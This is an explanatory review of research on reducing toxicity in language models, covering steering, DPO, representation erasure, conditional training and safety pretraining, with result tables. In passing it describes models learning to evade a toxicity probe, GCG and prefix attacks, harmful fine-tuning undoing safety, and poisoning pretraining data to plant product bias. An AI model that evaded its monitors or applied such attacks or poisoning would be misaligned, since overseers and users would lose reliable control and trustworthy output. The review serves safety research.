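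Later tests of self-diagnosis gave mixed results. In *Analyzing the Limits of Self-Supervision in Handling Bias in Language*, Bauer, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, whether 1,209 Reddit posts contained bias. Its accuracy was 42.1%, and worked examples raised this to slightly above chance at best. The task was harder than the one Schick and colleagues had used, because people had written the posts and the question was about "bias" in general instead of a specific attribute such as a threat. Bauer and colleagues also counted any estimate above 50% as a "yes", whereas Schick and colleagues had chosen the best threshold for each model.

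*Diagnosing and Debiasing Corpus-Based Political Bias and Insults in GPT2* (Kumar, Ma and Zeligson, 2023) repeated the original experiments with GPT2-XL and added two attributes, insults and political bias. The model's average accuracy at recognising attributes was 65.8%. It recognised insults best (72%), yet self-debiasing lowered the average insult score by only 27% and political bias by 21%, compared with about 50% for the original six attributes. Kumar and colleagues point out that avoiding particular words works well against profanity, but a sentence can still be insulting without its swearword or partisan without the name "Trump".

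Newer models recognise toxicity far better. Zhang, Jiang and Zou (2026), in *Cleansing the Artificial Mind*, tested several on ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about social groups, many of them hateful but without rude words. The base version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B flagged every toxic statement but also 53% of the harmless ones. The version fine-tuned to follow instructions flagged every toxic statement and only 1% of the harmless ones. Yet when this version continued statements from the same dataset, 39.5% of what it wrote was toxic. It had almost all the knowledge needed for self-diagnosis but lacked a mechanism to apply it while writing.

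### Guidance from a second model

A developer can run another model alongside the main one instead of relying on the main model's own assessment of its output. DExperts uses two small models, one trained on clean text and one on toxic text, and favours tokens to which the first assigns a higher probability than the second does. GeDi uses a small model to estimate how each candidate token would affect the toxicity of the text. RAD uses a reward model to score candidate tokens, and a setting called β determines how much those scores count.

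These methods leave the main model's weights alone, but someone has to train the helper, and it must run for every token. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, proposed a method called TIDE that uses only an existing toxicity scorer. TIDE adjusts the prompt's embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent its tokens inside the model. It works as follows:

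1. The model writes a continuation, and the scorer rates it. If the score is below 0.5, the process ends.
2. Otherwise, TIDE adds small random changes to the embeddings, has the model write a new continuation for each changed version, and scores them all.
3. It averages the random changes, weighting each by how much it raised or lowered the score. This gives an estimate of the direction in which toxicity increases.
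4. It moves the embeddings a small step in the opposite direction and starts again.

Written out, the estimated direction is

g = (1/N) Σ [(Φ(X + μUᵢ) − Φ(X)) / μ] Uᵢ,

where X is the prompt's embeddings, Φ is the toxicity of the resulting continuation, each Uᵢ is one of N random changes and μ sets their size. With GPT-2 Large, the loop ran about three times per prompt on average. The changes are so small that each adjusted embedding still corresponds to its original token, so the prompt stays the same as far as a reader can tell.

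Saglam and Kalogerias compared the methods on 1,199 provocative openings. The toxic rate is the share of openings for which at least one of three continuations was toxic. Perplexity was calculated by running a larger model on the generated text, so it can't be compared with the self-debiasing figures.

| GPT-2 Large with | Toxic rate | Average of the highest toxicity scores | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
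| No treatment | 63.9% | 0.59 | 4.1 |
| DExperts | 56.2% | 0.53 | 4.2 |
| GeDi | 25.0% | 0.30 | 7.5 |
| RAD, β = 50 | 12.0% | 0.21 | 5.5 |
| RAD, β = 100 | 4.6% | 0.13 | 7.2 |
| TIDE | 0.3% | 0.16 | 5.5 |

TIDE's toxic rate is close to zero partly by design. It searches until Perspective API gives a score below 0.5, and the toxic rate counts scores above 0.5 from the same service. The average of the highest scores is a fairer measure. By that measure, TIDE still beats RAD at the same perplexity, but by a much smaller margin (0.16 against 0.21). TIDE also did better than the other methods when a different classifier graded the results.

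The low figure for DExperts may reflect the test conditions. The models ran with very little randomness, which makes one token far more likely than the rest, so small adjustments rarely change which token is chosen. Saglam and Kalogerias give this as the reason another decoding method failed in their comparison.

TIDE takes up to 9 seconds per prompt, compared with about 1 second for RAD. Both methods also reproduce the scorer's errors, including any tendency to label mentions of minorities as abuse.

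### Steering the activations

Steering needs no second model while the system runs. The developer gives the model pairs of toxic and harmless texts, records its activations for each, and subtracts the average for the toxic texts from the average for the harmless ones. The result is a vector *v* that points from toxic to harmless. During generation, the system then shifts the activations *z* by

*z* ← *z* + α σ *v*,

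where σ is the usual spread of the activations in that direction and α sets the strength. The extra computation is negligible, though the developer needs access to the model's internals.

The version in *CausalDetox*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), shifts only some of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. An older method chooses the heads whose activity best lets a probe tell toxic text from harmless text. Wang and colleagues instead choose heads by estimating how far each one's activity is both necessary and sufficient for toxicity. Choosing heads this way led to lower toxicity in all twelve combinations of four models and three datasets, sometimes by a small margin. The table shows the results of steering Llama-3-8B more and more strongly on one of the datasets.

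| Heads shifted | Strength α | Toxicity score | Perplexity | Fluency (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.48 | 13.0 | 1.47 |
| 36 | 5 | 0.36 | 13.4 | 1.37 |
| 36 | 10 | 0.23 | 21.9 | 0.79 |
| 72 | 10 | 0.01 | 29.9 | 0.45 |

The last setting almost eliminates toxicity, but only by ruining the text. At the gentle setting, two human raters gave average toxicity ratings of 0.18 with steering and 0.24 without. They rated a sample of 60 texts, so the difference is three or four texts at most.

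Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to the target. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering one behaviour affected others, using 67 behaviours in three models, and found that it often changed many of them. A developer cannot predict these side effects just by checking whether two steering vectors point the same way, because the vectors' similarity explained at most 23% of the pattern of effects. Some behaviours are also hard to steer. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier work in which the vectors for some concepts had the opposite of the intended effect.

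A plain instruction in the prompt may work as well as steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on two of Google's Gemma models, including prompting and fine-tuning as baselines. No steering method had a stronger effect than a well-written prompt without doing more damage to fluency, general ability or safety. However, the paper tested how well each method made the model express a given concept, such as a topic or style, not how well it suppressed toxicity. A prompt might do worse at that when the user is trying to provoke the model. Another advantage of steering is that the developer can adjust its strength continuously.

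### Preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a popular form of preference training because it does without a separate reward model. It takes a prompt with a preferred and a rejected answer, and minimises

loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(preferred) / π₀(preferred)) − log(π(rejected) / π₀(rejected)) ] ).

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start both ratios are 1, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the bracket becomes log 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. The formula compares the model with what it was before training, so DPO rewards a change in preference rather than fluent writing as such. The value of β controls how far the model may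 drift from its starting point.

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, used DPO to train four models on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On provocative openings, this lowered the average toxicity score of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.50 to 0.24. Steering the model by subtracting a probe's toxic direction at the last layer lowered the score only to 0.34. DPO reduced toxicity more than this kind of steering in all four models, and it adds no computation when the trained model runs.

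The same study found that DPO reduces toxicity mostly through tiny shifts across all the neurons in one type of layer. An earlier explanation was that DPO switches off a few "toxic neurons" in those layers, whose output promotes swearwords. Setting only those few neurons to their post-DPO activity in the model before DPO reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the drop in toxicity, depending on the model. Across the rest of the neurons, slightly more than half pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, and the others pushed more. The weights hardly changed, which suggests that the model can still write toxic text.

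How well DPO works also depends on the training pairs. Zhang and colleagues had each model generate its own pairs. As the model continued a statement, a program checked each new word against a list of 50 warning signs that the model had compiled from its own output. When a warning sign appeared, the model judged whether the sentence was toxic. If it was, the model rewrote it, and the original and the rewrite became a training pair. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote toxic text after DPO on three sets of pairs.

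| Source of the pairs | Toxic output |
|---|---|
| No further training | 39.5% |
| ParaDetox (rewrites by people) | 27.8% |
| DetoxLLM (rewrites by ChatGPT) | 25.3% |
| The model's own rewrites | 20.0% |

The algorithm was the same each time, so the differences come from curating the fine-tuning examples. However, the model's own rewrites had an advantage because they started from ToxiGen statements and the test used other ToxiGen statements. When Zhang and colleagues gave a rival method the same 6,000 prompts, the gap was small, with 11.4% toxic output for the model's own rewrites and 14.4% for the rival method. Scores on a general knowledge test did not fall.

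### Penalising or erasing internal representations

If DPO leaves the ability to write toxic text in place, a developer might try training on the activations themselves. The simplest version adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (probability of toxicity according to a probe).

A model might then learn from toxic data without picking up its tone. Wehner and Fritz (2025) tested this in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, using a Gemma model with 1 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the model's rate of toxic replies from 22% to 38% without the penalty and to 35% with it. They used only 100 prompts and a single training run, so even this small benefit is uncertain.

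A probe worked better for choosing examples. Wehner and Fritz had the model write five replies to each prompt, then paired the replies the probe rated least and most toxic for DPO. This lowered the toxic rate from 23% to 14%. When an ordinary text classifier chose the pairs instead, the rate fell to 11%.

When a model is trained against a probe, it may learn to produce toxicity that the probe can't detect instead of avoiding toxicity. That did not happen with the probe-based DPO, after which newly trained probes could still distinguish toxic replies from harmless ones (0.93 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). After DPO with the text classifier, new probes scored only 0.77. A developer who wants to keep monitoring the activations might therefore prefer the probe, even though it removes slightly less toxicity.

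Representation-erasure preference optimisation (REPO) goes further and tries to remove the difference between toxic and harmless text inside the model. Its inventors, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, start from the same kind of pairs as DPO. They attach a small classifier to the model's last layer and train it to tell, token by token, whether the activations come from a toxic or a harmless continuation. At the same time they train the language model to make the classifier fail. Left alone, this could wreck the model, so a second term in the objective keeps its predictions on harmless text close to those of the original. The language model minimises

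α × (divergence from the original on harmless text) − (1 − α) × (the classifier's error).

If toxic and harmless continuations produce the same activations at the last layer, they also produce the same next-word probabilities, and the model can no longer continue in a toxic way. This approach resembles unlearning, which researchers more often use to remove dangerous knowledge.

To test whether the effect lasts, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues fine-tuned each treated model on just ten toxic examples and measured its toxicity again. The figures are average toxicity scores on provocative openings.

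| | GPT-2 Medium | After ten toxic examples | Gemma-2B | After ten toxic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.51 | – | 0.49 | – |
| REPO | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| DPO | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Circuit breaking | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.40 |

REPO has a modest lead over DPO, and neither model returned to its original toxicity. The gap was much wider under another attack, in which a program searches for text that restores the original model's activations when placed before the prompt. In GPT-2 Medium, this raised the DPO version's toxicity from 0.22 to 0.66 and left the REPO version's unchanged. In Gemma-2B, the largest model tested, the DPO version's toxicity rose only from 0.24 to 0.27, so DPO's fragility seems to depend heavily on the model.

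REPO needs little more compute than DPO because the classifier it adds is tiny. Gemma-2B did as well on a general knowledge test after REPO as before it.

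## Does seeing harmful text make harmful output easier to suppress?

Training on toxic text probably makes toxic output easier to suppress, at least in small models. Steering and self-debiasing depend on a model's ability to tell toxic text from harmless text, and models trained on more abuse are better at this. In the main experiment, a model trained partly on posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, was more toxic than a model trained without them. After researchers steered both models, it was the less toxic of the two. No other team appears to have repeated that experiment, and related studies have had mixed results.

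### An early conjecture

Schick and colleagues proposed this idea to explain why self-debiasing helped RoBERTa more than the two BERT models. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, whereas RoBERTa's training data also included web pages that Reddit users linked to, which probably contain far more biased text.

But RoBERTa also started with more bias to remove. Self-debiasing closed 43% of RoBERTa's distance to an unbiased score and about 35% of BERT's, so RoBERTa's relative improvement was only modestly larger. RoBERTa was still the most biased of the three models afterwards.

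### How rarity could make a concept hard to steer

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard tested the idea directly. They start from the theory that a model represents more features (such as toxicity, the past tense or football) than its activations have dimensions. Some features must then share directions, and pushing the activations away from toxicity also moves them along whatever overlaps with it. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of feature *i* as

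Eᵢ = the largest value of |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features *j*,

where each v is a feature's direction, drawn as an arrow of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is at right angles to all the others. It is 1 if the direction coincides with another or points exactly the opposite way.

Suppose three features lie in a plane. If they are evenly spread, their lines are 60° apart and each has an entanglement of cos 60°, or 0.5. If two of them are only 30° apart, their entanglement rises to 0.87. The third can then lie 75° from both, with an entanglement of only 0.26. A developer can steer along the third with few side effects, but steering along either of the others moves its neighbour almost as far.

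Li and colleagues tested which features get the most room in a model by training a tiny one, with four dimensions, on sequences from three simple random processes. Each process cycled through four symbols, giving the model 12 features to represent. They varied one process's share of the text and repeated each training run ten times. When that process was rare, its features were more entangled than the rest. As its share grew, their entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the other features, about 0.8.

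Filtering the corpus may put toxicity in the same position as the rare process in the toy experiment. But extra data only brought the rare features level with the others, so the experiment doesn't support making toxicity more common than other concepts.

### Training on 4chan

Li and colleagues then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters. They trained every version on the same amount of clean text from C4, the filtered web corpus, and added enough 4chan posts to make up between 0% and 25% of the total, in steps of five points. They trained each version twice. Because the amount of clean text was fixed, the total grew with the share of 4chan posts, from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens.

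Adding 4chan text to the training data did no visible damage to general ability. At equal numbers of training tokens, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% without 4chan text to 32.8% when it made up 20% of the data. Both scores are fairly close to the 25% expected from guessing.

The team next trained probes to detect toxicity from the activity of each attention head, using 8,960 statements from ToxiGen, the dataset about social groups. On average, probes were 0.67 to 1.18 percentage points more accurate (95% confidence interval) in the version with 25% 4chan text than in the clean one. The average gain was small, but more heads had unusually accurate probes, which matters because steering uses only the heads with the most accurate probes.

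However, a probe can detect toxicity well even when the direction it uses is entangled with other concepts. The probe results therefore support the claim that the model distinguishes toxic text better, but not the claim that steering has fewer side effects.

### The ranking reverses under steering

The next table compares the clean version with the one trained on 10% 4chan text. Perspective API scored their continuations of 3,000 prompts from each of two datasets, from 0 (harmless) to 100 (toxic).

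| | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan text, no steering | 49.50 | 46.08 |
| Clean text, no steering | 41.40 | 31.15 |
| 4chan text, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| Clean text, weak steering | 36.30 | 24.83 |

Without steering, leaving out the 4chan text lowers toxicity on ToxiGen by 8.10 points. With weak steering, leaving it out *raises* toxicity by 20.05 points. If leaving out 4chan counts as curation and steering as the algorithm, the additive interactions are

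ToxiGen: 36.30 − 41.40 − 16.25 + 49.50 = +28.15 points

RealToxicityPrompts: 24.83 − 31.15 − 20.09 + 46.08 = +19.67 points.

Using both methods does worse than steering alone on both datasets, so the two are antagonistic. The product rule, which predicts about 13.6 on each dataset, leads to the same conclusion. However, if someone downloads the weights and removes the steering, the 4chan version is the more toxic of the two.

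#### Comparing the models at equal loss

To check how far steering had damaged the text, Li and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, the model's average error in predicting ordinary web text.

| Training text | Steering | Loss | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Weak | 2.63 | 36.30 | 24.83 |
| Clean | Medium | 2.72 | 28.31 | 20.41 |
| Clean | Strong | 2.88 | 19.82 | 13.33 |
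| 4chan | Weak | 2.65 | 16.25 | 20.09 |
| 4chan | Medium | 2.85 | 8.19 | 14.28 |
| 4chan | Strong | 3.23 | 2.63 | 7.11 |

Strong steering produces the lowest toxicity scores, but it also makes the model much worse at predicting text. It raises the 4chan version's loss from 2.62 without steering to 3.23, which increases its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

Strong steering raises the clean version's loss by only 0.28, less than half the increase in the 4chan version. Under the entanglement argument, the 4chan version's loss should rise less, because toxicity is less entangled with other concepts there. The same steering setting probably shifts the 4chan version's activations more. Steering usually scales each shift to the spread of the activations along the toxic direction, and that spread may be wider in a model trained on more abusive text.

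Comparing the versions at similar loss is therefore fairer than comparing them at the same steering strength. With weak steering, the losses are nearly equal and the 4chan version is less toxic on both datasets. With heavier steering, the closest match is between the 4chan version at medium strength (loss 2.85) and the clean version at full strength (loss 2.88). The 4chan version is still much less toxic on ToxiGen, scoring 8.19 against 19.82, but it scores slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts, with 14.28 against 13.33. Interpolating linearly between the clean version's medium and full strengths gives it a RealToxicityPrompts score of about 14.7 at a loss of 2.85, so the two versions are effectively tied on that dataset.

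The advantage may last longer on ToxiGen because ToxiGen is about hatred of minorities, which is common on 4chan's "Politically Incorrect" board, where the training posts came from. If so, the benefit depends on how closely the toxic training text resembles the toxicity the developer wants to suppress.

#### Prompting, fine-tuning and adversarial attacks

Li and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning, the preference-training method DPO, and a prompt asking for respectful, unbiased text. For each method, the losses of the two versions differ by at most 0.03, so these comparisons avoid the problem with strong steering.

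| Method | ToxiGen: clean | ToxiGen: 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: clean | RealToxicityPrompts: 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 | 31.15 | 46.08 |
| Prompt | 32.12 | 29.07 | 31.00 | 24.84 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 | 28.00 | 25.78 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 | 29.67 | 13.02 |

The ranking reverses every time, though only slightly after supervised fine-tuning. The DPO result is the best evidence for the claim, because the gap is wide on both datasets and text quality is almost the same. But DPO hardly worked on the clean version. Li and colleagues used a general collection of pairs of preferred and rejected answers, whereas Yang and colleagues halved Llama's toxicity with pairs chosen for toxicity. Such pairs might help the clean version more and narrow the gap.

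The team also attacked the models with GCG, which searches for a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. Without steering, the attack succeeded on 80% of requests to the clean version and 82% to the 4chan version. Strong steering lowered these figures to 46% and 38.5%. With 200 requests per model, the 7.5-point gap between the steered versions could easily be chance. The steered 4chan version also writes worse text, which may make its answers less useful to an attacker.

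### Would the same thing happen with a real filter?

Olmo-1B is tiny by current standards and was trained on about a thousandth as much text as Beam. Li and colleagues also trained each version only twice. They picked the 10% mix because it did best under steering, which exaggerates its advantage a little, but every other mix with 4chan text also did better than the clean version when steered.

A more serious weakness is that only Perspective API scored the output. As with Welbl and colleagues' filtered models, a lower score may partly mean that the model mentions minorities less often. Human raters could have settled whether it does.

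The experiment also adds toxic text to an already filtered corpus. A developer deciding whether to filter starts with ordinary web text, which contains less abuse than the 10% mix. Smaller amounts may still help, since DPO achieved about half the improvement with 5% 4chan text that it achieved with 10%.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) filtered a real corpus. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models, gave them safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics, which tends to weaken safety training. Afterwards, the model trained on unfiltered text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests, while the model trained only on the documents that a classifier rated safest complied with 43.8%. The difference is small and concerns compliance with dangerous requests rather than abusive language, but it supports Li and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues attacked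 models from the same project and found that the filtered ones did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication. Its models also had 1.7 billion parameters, and each was trained on 600 billion tokens. Some were trained only on safe text, while others switched at various points to a mix that included harmful web pages rewritten with warnings, turned into refusals, or labelled as unsafe. Under ordinary decoding, the models trained only on safe text were the least safe before fine-tuning. The earlier the switch, the better a probe could separate safe from unsafe text, though the gain was slight without the labels.

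These models learned from explanations, refusals and labels as well as from exposure to harmful text, so Sam and colleagues' results don't show that training on raw abuse is necessary. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) also suggests a gentler approach, since models whose pretraining data included reflections on safety classified unsafe text better than models given safety training only after pretraining.

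### From common to steerable

The argument for exposing models to harmful text is that they represent common concepts more cleanly, and that cleanly represented concepts are easier to steer. Each claim has some independent support.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied the first step by testing whether a simple edit to a model's activations could change a fact it states, such as making it say Miles Davis played the guitar instead of the trumpet. The more often the two halves of a fact appeared together in training, the more often the edit worked (a correlation of 0.82). It worked almost every time once the two halves had appeared together, on average, about 1,000 times for a 7-billion-parameter model, 2,000 times for a 6-billion-parameter model, and 4,000 times for a 1-billion-parameter model.

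Three models are too few to establish a trend. But if larger models need fewer examples, and toxicity behaves like these facts, the benefit that Li and colleagues found should shrink with scale. A corpus of trillions of tokens would contain plenty of abusive text even after filtering. C4 still has about two million documents that score 0.5 or more for toxicity.

Evidence for the second step comes from *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), which examined 24 families of concepts. The more linearly a model encoded a concept, the more strongly steering could shift its output, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.87. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar link across several families of models. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (2025) found that concepts became steerable during training as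 they became easier to separate. None of these studies varied how much text about a concept the model was trained on, so they support the mechanism but don't test Li and colleagues' remedy.

### Where cleaner data stays better

In image generation, cleaner training data still helps after a safeguard is added. For a corpus with 1.2% unsafe images, *No Safe Dose* reports all four rates needed to calculate how cleaner data and the safeguard interact.

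| Share of outputs judged unsafe | Ordinary text encoder | Safety-aligned text encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 20.6% | 13.0% |
| Filtered images | 16.6% | 9.6% |

The combined reduction is only 0.6 points less than the sum of the two separate reductions (additive interaction: 9.6 − 16.6 − 13.0 + 20.6 = +0.6). With the ordinary encoder, a model three times as large gave nearly the same results. Later fine-tuning on harmless pictures raised the unsafe rate most in the model trained on the cleanest data, by 8.7 points, but that model was still the safest.

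This result probably differs from Li and colleagues' because the safer encoder had learned about unsafe content in separate training, so filtering the image generator's data doesn't remove that knowledge. The same is true of the output filter that Welbl and colleagues combined with a filtered language model, where using both worked better than using either alone. Steering and prompting instead rely on the model's own concept of toxicity. A developer who plans to use an outside classifier therefore has less reason to keep toxic text in the corpus.

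Studies of other unwanted tendencies have not found a reversal either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the effects of training on text about AI behaving well or badly lasted through post-training and further harmless fine-tuning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in the training text that favoured one product or other entity over a rival. Fine-tuning left about 40% of the resulting bias in a 65-million-parameter model and less than 15% in models with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Even the larger models did not end up less biased than models trained without the comments.

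### Recognising a tone and knowing a subject

O'Brien and colleagues accept that exposure to bad data may help with tendencies such as toxicity, but doubt that it helps with precise knowledge. The clean Olmo-1B scored 41.40 on ToxiGen without having read any 4chan posts, because an insult needs only ordinary words and the prompt supplies the tone. Since filtering leaves that ability largely in place, developers still need to suppress it, and suppression works better if the model recognises abuse. But a model that has never read how to make a virus more contagious, and cannot work it out, lacks the ability that developers would want to suppress. Training it on the relevant documents would give developers a better concept to use in steering it, but would also give the model the dangerous ability.

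More exposure also makes knowledge harder to remove. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) trained small models on invented biographies and found that unlearning worked less well on the ones the models had seen more often. The same was true of real facts in a 7-billion-parameter model. This is compatible with Merullo and colleagues' results, because a common fact can be easy to override while the model runs and still be hard to erase from its weights.

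A model may not need dangerous details to recognise a dangerous subject. Ordinary textbooks explain what a virus is and how it spreads, which could be enough for a model to notice that a question is about making one more dangerous. It is less clear whether the model would then refuse reliably, because the evidence on refusal training in models trained on filtered data is mixed.

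## Can harmful text be rewritten, labelled or countered instead of deleted?

Developers can label harmful text, rewrite it or counter it with good examples instead of deleting it, at least when the aim is to reduce harmful tendencies. In most experiments so far, these methods made models safer than deletion did. The largest gains came when a prompt or decoding rule also used the labels. However, these methods can leave dangerous facts in the data, and the safety they add can disappear when someone fine-tunes the model towards different behaviour.

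### Conditional training

The simplest alternative to deleting toxic text is to label it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, did this with a method called conditional training, which works as follows:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus for toxicity.
2. A program puts a "good" label before each sentence that scores below a threshold and a "bad" label before each of the others.
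3. The model learns to predict the labelled corpus in the ordinary way, including the labels.
4. When the model is in use, the developer starts each text with the "good" label.

For a sentence *x* with label *c*, training maximises

log π(*c*, *x*) = log π(*c*) + log π(*x* | *c*),

where π is the probability that the model assigns. The first term trains the model to predict whether a toxic sentence is coming. The second trains it to write the kind of sentence that the label announces.

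Suppose 10% of the sentences that follow a certain opening are toxic. An ordinary model continues that opening with a toxic sentence about 10% of the time. After conditional training, the "good" label steers the model towards the other 90%. If the classifier missed one toxic sentence in ten, one in every 91 sentences labelled "good" is toxic, so the rate falls to about 1.1%. A filter that used the same classifier would leave the same 1.1% in the data, but the conditional model also learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from the sentences the filter would have deleted.

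Conditional training is a form of curation because it adds labels to the corpus and leaves the training procedure unchanged. But it is also an algorithmic method, since, as the formula shows, its objective differs from that of ordinary pretraining, which maximises log π(*x*), and it changes how the developer runs the model. Korbak and colleagues classify it as an objective.

"Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences" compared conditional training, which labels the training text, with filtering and with three objectives that use the original, unlabelled text. Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of unprompted text from 0.0141 to 0.0011, and filtering came second. Two of the three objectives give toxic sentences less weight, and they helped only slightly. The third, unlikelihood training, lowers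 the probability of every token in a toxic sentence. It was the most resistant to prompts designed to provoke abuse, but it made the model much worse at predicting the last word of a passage. Filtering also harmed that ability, but conditional training did not.

Labels also worked better when they were used from the start of pretraining. When Korbak and colleagues pretrained a model normally and switched to conditional training halfway through, it ended up more toxic, and switching for only the last 10% of the data was worse still. These models were very small, though, and the same classifier was used to label the training text and score the output.

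### Labels in plain English

In *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023) replaced the special labels with ordinary sentences such as "This is a non-toxic post." They split the corpus into passages of 2,000 tokens and scored each for toxicity with Perspective API. They added a toxic label to 90% of the passages scoring 0.5 or more and a non-toxic label to 90% of those scoring below 0.1. About 65% of the corpus stayed unlabelled, so the models also learned to handle text without a label.

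The researchers trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters and generated 25 continuations per prompt with each. With the non-toxic label in front of the prompt, the chance of at least one toxic continuation was 61% lower than for an ordinary model. Filtering lowered it by only 17%, but the filter was mild. It replaced the most toxic 4% of passages with cleaner ones, so the comparison is weak evidence about the much stricter filters that Welbl and colleagues tested.

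Most of the benefit depended on including the label when the model was used. Without it, the reduction shrank by 54 percentage points to about 7%, less than the filter achieved. Anyone who downloads the weights can leave out the label or ask for toxic text instead.

### Rewriting, refusals and warning tags

Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining*, the project in which training only on the safest documents backfired, tested several ways of using the unsafe ones. Maini and colleagues scored web text from 0 (safe) to 5 and treated it according to its score:

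- **Rewriting.** An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 so that it explained the risks or the history. For example, it turned a page about a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child.
- **Refusals.** Text that scored 4 or 5 became dialogues in which someone makes a harmful request and an assistant declines and explains why.
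- **Moral lessons.** The Llama model turned those dialogues into educational articles about why the behaviour is wrong.
- **Warning tags.** A program inserted a special token at random points in unsafe text, at 5% of positions.

After safety fine-tuning, even the model pretrained on ordinary web text complied with only 1.6% of harmful requests. The differences appeared after the further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

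| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered after maths fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Safest text only | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 23.0% |
| The same, with warning tags and safety-guided decoding | 8.3% |

In Maini and colleagues' results, rewriting lowered the rate by 10.2 points, refusals lowered it by 8.5, and moral lessons lowered it by 2.1. These results do not support their description of moral lessons as the most valuable type of data. The lessons may have had a smaller effect partly because they came last and covered the same requests as the refusals.

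The model also remained about as useful as the ordinary one. It scored about as well on general tests, and when given 300 harmless requests that sounded harmful, it was no more likely to refuse them.

#### Decoding with the tags

The last row of the table is for curation combined with an algorithm called SafeBeam. As the model writes, SafeBeam keeps several candidate texts and extends each by one token. It then checks how likely the warning tag is to come next in each candidate, discards the half where the tag is most likely, and keeps the most probable of the rest.

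Nobody can measure SafeBeam alone, because it has nothing to look for in a model that has never seen the tag. The closest substitute is a model that Maini and colleagues pretrained on ordinary web text and introduced to the tags only in fine-tuning. It complied with about 30% of harmful requests after the maths training. If that stands in for the algorithm alone, the additive interaction is

8.3 − 23.0 − 30 + 38.8 = −5.9 percentage points.

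The product rule predicts 17.8%, so the combination does better than expected on both scales. The estimate is rough because the model that reached 8.3% had also seen the tags throughout pretraining. SafeBeam also replaces random sampling with a search for probable text, which alone may have made the output safer.

### When should safety data begin?

Sam and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, began adding this material 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining. The best starting point depended on the method used to select the model's words.

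| Test | Best start with ordinary sampling | Best start with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After safety fine-tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After maths fine-tuning | 0% or 20% | 0% |
| Prompts with an adversarial suffix | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam probably benefits from an early start because it relies on the model associating the tag with unsafe text, and the probe results suggest that this association is stronger when the tags come early. Sam and colleagues do not explain why the adversarial suffixes are an exception.

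A developer therefore has to choose the training data and the decoding rule together. With SafeBeam, the early start made that model refuse slightly more harmless requests, but the answers it gave were more helpful.

Models that start safety training earlier also see more safety data in total, and Sam and colleagues did not correct for this. More data cannot be the whole explanation, because with ordinary sampling some models that started later were safer. But the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity.

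### Rewriting abusive language

Maini and colleagues measured compliance with dangerous requests, while Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *Detoxification for LLM* whether rewriting also reduces abusive language. A 3-billion-parameter model rewrote a collection of hateful statements, keeping as much of the meaning as possible. A smaller model, trained on the original statements, ran alongside it. When the smaller model gave a word a much higher probability than the larger model did, the system made that word less likely in the rewrite.

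The system produced several versions of each statement and kept the one with the highest value of

½ (1 − toxicity) + ½ (similarity to the original).

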